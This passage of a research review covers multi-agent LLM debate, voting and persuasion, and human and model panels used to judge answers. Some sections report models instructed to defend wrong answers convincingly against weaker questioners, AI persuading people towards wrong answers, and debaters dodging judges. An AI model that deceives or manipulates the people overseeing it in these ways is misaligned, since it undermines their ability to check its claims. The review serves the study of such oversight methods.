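| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's average was lower after two rounds of discussion mostly because of arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time without discussion and 76% after two rounds. On the other six sets combined, both methods were right about 73% of the time. For Llama, the vote without discussion did better even when arithmetic was excluded.

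Choi and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model of how beliefs change. Suppose a language model's belief is an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round it receives five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. If all five models have the same beliefs, it adds three right balls and two wrong ones on average, so its expected chance of being right stays at 60%. In a particular debate, it might add four right balls or four wrong ones, which changes the odds in later rounds. The chance of being right is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its present value.

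This also suggests why discussion can be less accurate than voting alone. If five models are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them unanimous without making them more accurate on average, the group is right only 60% of the time, because the models now make the same errors and voting can't cancel them out.

The urn model assumes that models count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so it leaves out how discussion is supposed to help. The data fit this assumption fairly well, since the models' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round. Discussion helped a great deal when Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop models from changing correct answers, and Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%. When they favoured the majority's answer instead, which doesn't require an answer key,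 accuracy was about 76.3% after two rounds, slightly lower than with the plain vote.

Some of the benefit credited to discussion may come from reconsidering the question. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions. Where the copies disagreed, each one then either reconsidered alone or read the others' reasoning first. The vote was right 76.2% of the time at the start and 77.35% after either method, though discussion used 57% more tokens. The two methods differed in which questions the vote got right, with 107 correct only after discussion and another 107 correct only after reconsidering alone. On the disputed questions, individual copies were right 45.9% of the time after discussion and 42.2% after reconsidering alone, but this gain didn't improve the vote.

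Discussion appeared to help much more in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which tested small groups of models on logic puzzles. The characters in each puzzle are knights, who tell the truth; knaves, who lie; and spies, who may do either. The models discussed one character at a time and then voted on each character's role. The share of puzzles they solved completely rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

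Part of this rise reflects the group's low starting score. Before the discussion, the average model solved 35% of the four-character puzzles by itself, twice the group's score, so weaker models were evidently outvoting stronger ones. The discussion also made each model reconsider every character, and Wu and colleagues did not test how much the models would have improved by reconsidering without exchanging arguments. When the vote produced no majority, a stronger model such as GPT-5 decided. The experiment shows that the whole procedure works on these puzzles, but not how much of the improvement came from exchanging arguments.

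### How a correct minority gives way

Wynn and colleagues tested how discussion affects correct answers, using ten groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each group answered common-sense questions, a general knowledge exam and primary-school mathematics. After two rounds of discussion, the group's vote was less accurate than before in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions, though many of these changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. The largest fall was from 40% to 28%, by a group of one Llama and two Mistrals on the knowledge exam. Models changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model shared it.

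Suppose five models debate the final price of a £50 coat after a shop raises the price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The right answer is £48, because the cut is 20% of £60. Two models answer £48, but the other three assume that the changes cancel out and answer £50. In each round, a model with the right answer gives it up with a probability of 40% if one other model agrees with it, and 70% if none does. The three mistaken models never change their answer.

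| | Two models say £48 | One model says £48 | No model says £48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After round one | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| After round two | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The most likely result of the first round is that one of the two models in the minority switches to £50, which leaves the other alone and more likely to switch too. After two rounds there is a 55% chance that all five models say £50. A vote at the start would also have given £50, but only by three to two. A user who saw that split would know the answer was in doubt. In a judged debate, the model that answered £48 would have had a reason to keep arguing, and the judge could have checked its sum.

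Models that start with a wrong answer do sometimes change it, but this depends heavily on how many models are on each side. Hao and colleagues used the answer key to put together sets of four answers, then showed them to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of the four answers was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

In the logic puzzles, too, models rarely corrected a wrong answer that most of their group shared. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began a round agreeing with a wrong majority, it ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its groups. Every model that began a round agreeing with a correct majority kept the right answer at least 97% of the time.

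Following the majority isn't always harmful. Hao and colleagues looked at copies that kept their answer when reconsidering alone but switched to another copy's answer when they saw it. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316, about a third, from one wrong answer to another. Wynn and colleagues found a worse balance with weaker models.

### Models that argue without changing their minds

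Recent models may have the opposite problem and change their answers too rarely. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The models were Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. Depending on the kind of group, models ended with their starting answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

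The tone of the discussion made little difference to the answers. When Qian told models to look for common ground, they strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 71–96% of replies. When Qian told them to test each position hard, the share fell to 10–19%. Even then, models seldom changed their answers. In a further test, Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's main conclusion, and the other model changed its answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

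GPT-4o looks far less steady in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, where it changed 37% of its answers when simply asked to reconsider. But that figure covers only questions on which copies of GPT-4o had already disagreed, so the model was probably unsure of its answers. The rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. We can't tell from Qian's study whether the newer models were resisting bad arguments or ignoring good ones, because its questions have no correct answers. Either way, a discussion that changes almost no answers can't make a vote much more accurate.

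### Shared errors and mixed groups

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Using different models should help, but they often fail on the same questions too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). That is about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from how often pairs of language models fail together, though the ratio is uncertain with only 17 cases.

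Chen proves that the number of mistakes that pairs of models share does not determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In both groups below, any two models share exactly one mistake.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is wrong on | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Model B is wrong on | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| Model C is wrong on | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
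| Questions where nobody is right | 1 | None |
| Questions a majority gets right | 2, 3 and 4 | 4 |

In the first group, a vote gets three questions right, and no way of choosing among the models' answers could do better. In the second, at least one model is right on every question, but the majority is right on only one. Discussion could help the second group a great deal, but only if two mistaken models can recognise that the third is right. If the models follow the majority instead, discussion will make things worse.

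The best evidence for mixing models comes from *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath. Four different models, with 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Over four rounds, each model criticised all the others' answers and then revised its own. Pecher told the models to look for errors in each other's answers, which makes the procedure more adversarial than that of Du and colleagues.

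The mixed group became more accurate over the rounds. It did not improve when the models revised alone or received irrelevant comments in place of criticism, so the content of the criticism seems to have mattered. Groups of four identical models stayed level or got worse. But only one of the three models used in those groups was also in the mixed group, so differences between the models may partly explain the contrast. A group of four different small models also became less accurate, so mixing models was not enough by itself.

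Pecher's transcripts include several cases where a mistaken majority talked a model out of a correct answer. In a few debates, one model convinced the rest that another member of the group was a different model from the one named in the transcript.

### What it would take to beat the best member

A group's average accuracy can rise because weak models learn from a strong one, even when a user would do better to ask the strong one alone. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, discussion raised the accuracy of a group with one copy of each model from 57.8% to 63.4% on the knowledge exam, but GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% by itself. In a ten-question check of Pecher's mixed group, the largest model did slightly worse in the debate than when it revised alone, while the other three mostly did better. Wu and colleagues likewise concluded that the strongest member sets the limit on what a group can achieve.

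A group of models is right more often than its best member only if the others correct that member more often than they mislead it. In Chen's results for 15 models on a hard exam, the best model was right on 85% of the questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3%. On the remaining 12%, the best model was wrong but at least one other was right, so choosing perfectly among the models' answers would add 12 percentage points.

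Suppose the best model abandons 5% of its correct answers during discussion, and the group adopts its mistakes. That lowers accuracy by 4.25 points. To make up for this, the group would have to settle on the right answer on more than a third of the questions that the best model gets wrong but at least one other member gets right. On many of those questions, only a small minority of members may have the right answer.

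Chen also tested whether a program could pick the right model for each question in an easier mix. Four such programs did little or no better than always using the best model. They saw only the question, whereas models in a discussion also see one another's reasoning. A discussion could also exceed the 12-point limit by producing a right answer that no model gave at first, as sometimes happened with Du and colleagues' models. This seems to be rare on multiple-choice questions. Hao and colleagues' models changed their answers about 2,600 times after reading the others' reasoning, but only 38 of those changes were to an answer that none of the others had given.

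Outperforming the best member therefore depends on whether models can recognise a sound argument that most of the group rejects. In judged debate the judge needs this ability, but here every member needs it, including the weakest. Qian suggests giving the members different information or tools, because models with the same prompt and similar knowledge seldom have new information to share. A fact that only one model has could give the others a better reason to change their answers than a majority does, though Qian has not tested this.

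## People as debaters and questioners

A person can take part in a debate before the verdict by arguing for an answer or questioning the models. Models with similar training have few new facts to give each other, but a person may have some, such as what a patient told them or why they are asking the question. Most evidence about people as debaters comes from experiments in which people argued on both sides, usually because models could not yet argue well.

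### One argument each, then a reply

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates in which each side made one argument. Fourteen freelance writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each could write at most 500 characters and quote up to three short passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer.

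Judges were right 63–70% of the time with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. They were right 72–74% of the time when they also saw the passages, and 68–72% when they saw both the passages and the arguments. The passages helped, but the arguments added nothing measurable. Ten extra words made judges about one percentage point more likely to choose an answer. In a survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they had stopped using the arguments because they mistrusted them.

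The two arguments did not respond to each other, so the researchers added replies in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers wrote replies attacking the existing arguments, and 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with passages alone, 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the replies. These differences could be due to chance. When the researchers increased the penalty for a wrong answer, judges abstained more often and were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

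In both experiments, judges could read part of the story themselves, and the comparison group saw the passages the writers had found. The experiments therefore measured what argument adds once a judge already has the best evidence. Khan and colleagues' model judges even did better when they saw quotations without arguments.

### Longer debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, 12 of them from the university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verified quotation, and the judge could request another round in exchange for a small deduction from their score.

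Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, compared with 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. The researchers introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, so the two groups differed in who took part and how much practice they had, although partial checks for such differences supported the result.

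This result is consistent with the earlier ones because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has good quotations, while Michael and colleagues asked whether an opponent helps a judge who depends on debaters for every quotation. Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw the chosen quotations without the arguments, so the quotations may account for most of the benefit.

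The researchers then looked for the causes of each wrong verdict and often found several. Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
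| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

More skilled debaters might avoid the most common problem in the debates, which was the honest side's poor use of evidence. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters in their study may not have found the best ways to deceive a judge.

### GPT-4 in the debaters' place

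When GPT-4 argued instead of people, human judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 debated poorly. It seldom engaged with the other side's points, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Adding an opponent helps little when judges can already tell that a single consultant is defending the wrong answer. Debate between models did show an advantage in the later experiment by Khan and colleagues, who used a newer model and selected its most persuasive arguments.

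Michael and colleagues also scored their judges on confidence and time. A judge's score was log₂ of the probability they had given the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50-50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. On average, judges beat that score only in debates between people, where they averaged −0.89, compared with between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions.

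### Contests of persuasion

The best-known debates between people and a machine involved IBM's Project Debater, a system that could listen to an opponent and deliver a four-minute speech. In 2018 it faced two Israeli debaters on subsidies for space exploration and greater use of telemedicine. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, who held the record for competition victories, on whether governments should subsidise preschools. Such motions have no known correct answer, so a debate over them can show only who was more convincing.

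The same is true of most controlled studies since then. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, arguing an assigned side of questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. No separate judge took part, and the researchers measured how far each participant's opinion moved towards the opponent's side.

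GPT-4 was not measurably more persuasive than people unless it had personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and politics. With those details, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. The original paper also concluded that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive than it was without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion because the correct calculation gave p = .07 instead of .04.

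In every other condition, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. That could be a problem when someone argues in a debate and then helps to decide it, since arguing may have changed their mind.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled many such studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people, though results depended strongly on the context. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with newer models and much stronger human opponents, found a clear difference. The human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which British policy issues to use, prepared for about eight paid hours, and then tried to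 persuade members of the public in one-to-one text chats, competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

Human debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about another topic. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the human debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their performance.

The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

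These were also conversations with a single persuader, closer to consultancy than to debate. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports a two-sided contest in which an AI system won 17 of 20 simulated rounds against cases written by people. But a model chose the winners, and nobody answered the system's objections.

### Persuasion with an answer key

One experiment does connect persuasion to truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong one on the rest.

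| Persuader | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 71.5% |
| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 74.9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of honest and dishonest attempts. Claude was more persuasive than the human advisers by about 10 points when misleading people, but by only 3.5 points when helping them. Quiz takers would therefore have been slightly more accurate with the human advisers.

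This is partly because people usually accepted the right answer whoever argued for it, which left Claude little room to do better. Still, the pattern matches Khan and colleagues' result with a model judge, whose accuracy fell as a lone consultant became more skilled. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an opponent would have protected the quiz takers.

### Why questions have added so little

Letting judges ask about whatever still puzzled them did not clearly improve their accuracy in two studies. Khan and colleagues let some human judges write to the debaters after each round, and both debaters could use the message in later rounds. These judges were as accurate as those who only read a finished debate. Model judges became less accurate when a model asked the questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a model judge's questions had no significant effect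 in preliminary tests, so the researchers left them out of the main experiments.

The most likely explanation is that the opponent already asks the difficult questions. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to address a concern of the judge's in only 5% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, although that figure includes debates where the judge could not ask questions. Poor choice of quotations was a much bigger problem, and a judge who hasn't read the story can't tell which passage is missing.

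Questions may matter more when there is no opponent. In tests with model judges, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with extra rounds of consultancy but not with extra rounds of debate. They suspect that the judge trusts a consultant less after more questioning.

Debaters also learn from a question what the judge doubts. In Michael and colleagues' study, they could even see the judge's current probabilities. An honest debater can respond with the missing evidence, but a dishonest one learns which weakness to cover. These effects may partly cancel out, though no experiment has measured them separately.

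Questions can stop a debater from evading a point only if the rules penalise evasion. People defending wrong answers in OpenAI's 2019 debates often dodged questions. A judge can count silence against a debater, but a fluent reply that avoids the question is harder to mark down. Cross-examining a copy of the model might expose such a reply, but the experiments on judges' questions did not include this.

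### Questioning a model until its claim is proved

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers when a person can safely accept a model's claim after questioning the model, without an opposing debater. In complexity theory, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a powerful prover that may be lying. The paper replaces the usual verifier, a program that never makes a mistake, with a person who sometimes does.

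The review follows these rules:

1. The claim stays fixed. If the model changes its answer, a new review begins.
2. In each round, the person asks for a detail and checks it. They may also ask for clarification, but this uses up a round and doesn't count as evidence.
3. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim.
4. Each passed check multiplies a running score, which starts at 1. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.
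5. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

The value of a passed check depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim could pass the check if the person carried it out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Together they limit how often a false claim can pass in practice:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

A passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄.

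Suppose a person checks a model's product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. A standard randomised test catches a wrong product at least half the time, so q is 0.5. If the person does each test correctly 99% of the time, q̄ is 0.505 and each pass nearly doubles the score. To keep the risk of accepting a wrong product below 5%, the score must reach 20, which takes five passes.

A correct product must also pass those five tests. If an honest model gives an adequate reply 99% of the time, the chance of acceptance is at least (0.99 × 0.99)⁵, or about 90%. More tests would make accepting a false claim less likely but would give a true claim more chances to fail.

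The limit on false acceptances holds however the model answers, provided q and c are right for every strategy it could use, including presenting accurate records in a confusing way so that the person makes a mistake. The other guarantee, that a true claim will probably pass, also requires an honest model that answers reliably and enough rounds to reach the required score.

### The check that an opponent would find

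The paper's main example is a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, comparing those two entries is enough to reject the claim. The difficulty is knowing which entries to compare.

Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. A schedule with a single conflict has a 99% chance of passing a correct check. If the organiser gets up to 10% of checks wrong, a schedule must pass 332 checks in a row to bring the risk of accepting one with a conflict down to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be better, because it takes 200 checks and would miss a single conflict at most 1% of the time.

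The matrix test works because each random check tests the whole product. The schedule resembles the fragile arguments in Li and colleagues' debate protocol, where one wrong part overturns the conclusion but random sampling rarely finds the error. An opponent who knew about the conflict could point to Lee's two sessions, and the organiser would only have to compare those two.

The organiser can also follow up suspicious entries, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. Follow-up questions may well find a conflict sooner, but they don't add to the guaranteed chance of finding one, because the model's answers could have steered the organiser away from the problem. Free-form questions to debaters have the same weakness, since nobody knows how likely they are to expose a false answer.

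No person has yet tried the procedure. The paper's simulations used a second model as the questioner and did not apply the scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. Haiku accepted 18 when the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. On a harder exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's acceptance was not evidence that an answer was correct.

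### A person against a model

None of these experiments had a person debate a model in front of a separate judge on questions with known answers, so any claim about what would happen in such a debate is an inference.

A person could settle a question with a fact that no model has. A nurse might know, for example, that a patient stopped taking a medicine last week. But debate relies on an opponent who can challenge false claims, and a model that has never heard of the patient couldn't tell if the nurse were wrong. The judge therefore couldn't treat the lack of a challenge as evidence that the claim is true, and would need a pharmacy record or other independent evidence.

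The answers to some questions also depend on what the person asking wants. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may need to find this out before they commit to an answer. They also warn that a debater could use the conversation to persuade the person to frame the question in a way that leads to an answer against that person's interests.

Unequal skill is a second difficulty. Two copies of a model are evenly matched, but a person defending the truth could lose to a model that writes faster and knows more. The result when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down suggests that equal limits on length and time should help, although they measured changes of opinion, not correct verdicts. The organisers could also repeat the debate with the sides swapped. If the same answer won both times, the difference in skill would be a less likely explanation. However, repeating the debate would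 double the work, and each side would already know the other's best arguments.

Debate training is zero-sum, but human debaters' incentives are seldom so directly opposed. Parrish and colleagues paid writers 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents each time a judge chose a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 50-50, both debaters get −1. If the judge ends at 90-10, the winner gets −0.15 and the loser −3.32, an average of −1.74. A debater who wins half of such debates would therefore score better if every debate ended in a tie. The debaters were students from a debate team and probably wanted to win anyway, but a system trained on these scores could learn to keep the judge undecided.

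A model in training also changes faster than a person learns. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn along with the model it criticised was no better than no critic. A human critic might similarly fall behind a model that has practised against thousands of objections, unless new people with different objections keep joining the debates.

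## Panels of people, and a person among models

A person can also join after the arguments are over, as one of several judges on a panel. How much that person's vote matters depends on who else is on the panel.

### When one vote counts

If three judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6³), and exactly two are right in another 43.2% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). For three judges who are each right with probability p,

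majority accuracy = 3p² − 2p³.

If judges err independently and each is right 50% of the time, a majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge. With three such judges who are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35.2% of the time.

Real panels gain less than this because people tend to make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. The formula predicts 75.6% for a majority of three, but actual majorities were right 70.5% of the time, so they achieved about a third of the expected gain.

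On a panel of one person and two models, the person's vote matters only when the models disagree. If the models always take opposite sides, the person decides every case, and the panel is exactly as accurate as the person.

Suppose a panel of two models and a person answers two-choice questions by majority vote. If each model is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both will be right on 64% of questions and they will disagree on 32%. A person who is right on 60% of the disputed questions brings the panel's accuracy to 83.2% (0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6). A person who is right on only half of them leaves it at 80%, the same as one model. The person's accuracy on the other questions makes no difference, because the two models already form a majority.

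### Three people who read the same debate

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel in their study of unfamiliar scientific topics. The first two rows of the table count the decisions of 72 groups of three, and the last two count individual answers.

| | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
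| 127 people who discussed the debate with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 105 people who discussed the debate with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both gains from voting are significant (p = .028), but nobody in the study voted as a group. The researchers afterwards sorted 216 people from the debate and discussion arms into trios whose members had read the same debate.

Most of the 19-point gain came from the debate. Of the 216 people, 43 changed from a wrong answer to the right one and 15 changed the other way, a net gain of 13 points. Voting makes such a gain look larger when accuracy starts below 50% and ends above it, because it lowers the first figure and raises the second. If individuals were right 45.4% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after, the formula gives the observed results of 43.1% and 62.5%. On this estimate, a panel of three took three times the work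 of one member and was about four points more accurate.

In the weighted vote, the answer with the highest total confidence wins, so one person who is 90% confident outvotes two who are each 40% confident. After the debate, this method gave the right answer for 47 of the 72 trios, compared with 45 for a simple majority. A difference of two trios is too small to show that weighting helps.

Voting could not correct a belief that most of a trio shared. When most members began with the true general belief about the topic, the trio's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. When most began with the false one, it rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, so the majority was still usually wrong. The study used equal numbers of each type of trio, so a developer who recruited judges for a subject that most people misunderstand would get worse results than the study's overall average.

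### Talking it over

After reading the debate and giving a verdict, the 127 people in the human discussion arm joined text chats in groups of two to four. A researcher posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Everyone then answered again individually.

Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched away from it. Average confidence still rose, from 65.8 to 71.1 on a 100-point scale. Like consultancy, discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. One likely reason is that everyone in a group had read the same debate and been told not to look anything up, so they had little new information to share.

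### One person in a room with two models

In the hybrid arm, each person also gave a verdict before and after reading the debate. They then joined a chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told whether the other participants were people or models. Each model had an invented demographic profile, and one had instructions to hold the true general belief about the topic while the other was to hold the false one. The models' opening arguments, written in advance, were already on the screen. After three turns of discussion, with messages limited to 50 words, the person gave a final answer alone. The group did not vote, so the models could affect the result only by changing the person's mind.

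The researchers meant the models to take opposite sides, but the two gave the same answer in about a third of rooms. After the discussion, the model with the true belief was right 88.4% of the time and the other model 24.4%. These percentages fit 86 rooms, where both models were right in 20, both were wrong in nine, and they disagreed in 57. If each room had voted, the person would have cast the deciding vote in those 57 and could not have changed the result in the other 29. With a person who was right 57% of the time, the vote would have been right in about 61% of rooms.

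The discussion led nine people to the right answer and six away from it. That net gain of three people out of 105 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of about ten.

The study also cannot show whether people do better discussing a debate with models or with other people, because the groups differed before any discussion. Reading a debate, which everyone did in the same way, raised accuracy much less in the hybrid arm than in the other two, though chance could account for this difference. People in the hybrid arm also started out more confident than those in the human groups (63 against 56) and were paid less (£10.40 an hour against £17.50).

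Combining the three arms gives a better estimate of the effect of reading a debate. Of the 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after, a gain of about ten points.

### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven models judge the debates. They gave each model a true or false belief about the topic, so that one belief always had a majority of one. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models with different invented profiles.

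As in model groups without a judge, minorities tended to give way. In panels of three copies, a model that was alone in its view after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, versus 8.2% for models in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minorities gave way even when they were right. In panels of seven copies, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct one only 8.6% of the time.

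Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022), a loss of 19 of 386 panels. However, panels that failed to agree counted as wrong, and these made up about 16 panels (4.1%), so they could account for most of the loss. A developer could respond to a failure to agree by asking a person, which would make it much less harmful than a wrong verdict.

Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). These panels had started at 61.3% and declined during the debate, so part of the gain was a recovery. Panels of seven copies went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The models and the profiles were varied together, so either could have produced the benefit. The models in mixed panels also followed their assigned false beliefs less reliably, and discussion may just have prompted some of them to use what they already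 knew.

Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When most copies of a model are told to believe something false, adding more copies in the same proportion leaves the majority wrong.

### When all the models disagree with the person

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured how people respond to a panel of AI advisers. They asked 260 people in Japan to each make 50 predictions about a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each person made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

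With three advisers instead of one, people made better final predictions about income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not about reoffending. Five advisers brought no further benefit. The table shows what people did when they disagreed with the majority of three advisers.

| Task | Kept a right answer: advisers unanimous, advisers split | Corrected a wrong answer: advisers unanimous, advisers split |
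|---|---|---|
| Income | 21%, 60% | 90%, 46% |
| Reoffending | 42%, 75% | 54%, 31% |
| Dating | 32%, 65% | 59%, 37% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a right answer, but less likely to correct a wrong one. A dissenter therefore helps most when the majority is often wrong, and may do more harm than good when the majority is usually right.

People also respond to how agreement develops over time. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions most and fastest when all three agents opposed them from the start, and least when only one did. When one agent opposed the person at first and the other two joined it later, people ended up more confident than when they faced a single dissenter throughout.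 Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like growing evidence even when nobody has added any. They did not measure accuracy.

A group can also adopt the models' way of describing a problem. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked groups to agree on a description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds, working in randomly chosen pairs. When one participant in eight was a model, the models tended to move towards the people's wording. When a third or more were models, people moved towards the models' wording more than the models moved towards theirs. Groups with few models settled on descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups that were three quarters models preferred "triangle" and "square". The task had no right answer, but a judge who adopts the models' terms may stop noticing what those terms leave out.

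### How models treat a person who disagrees

A person on a mixed panel may also change the models' answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models respond differently to people than to other models. They gave 12 models questions with one right answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistant" and 11.8% when they were labeled "human participant". The rate with the human label was not significantly different from the rate with no label.

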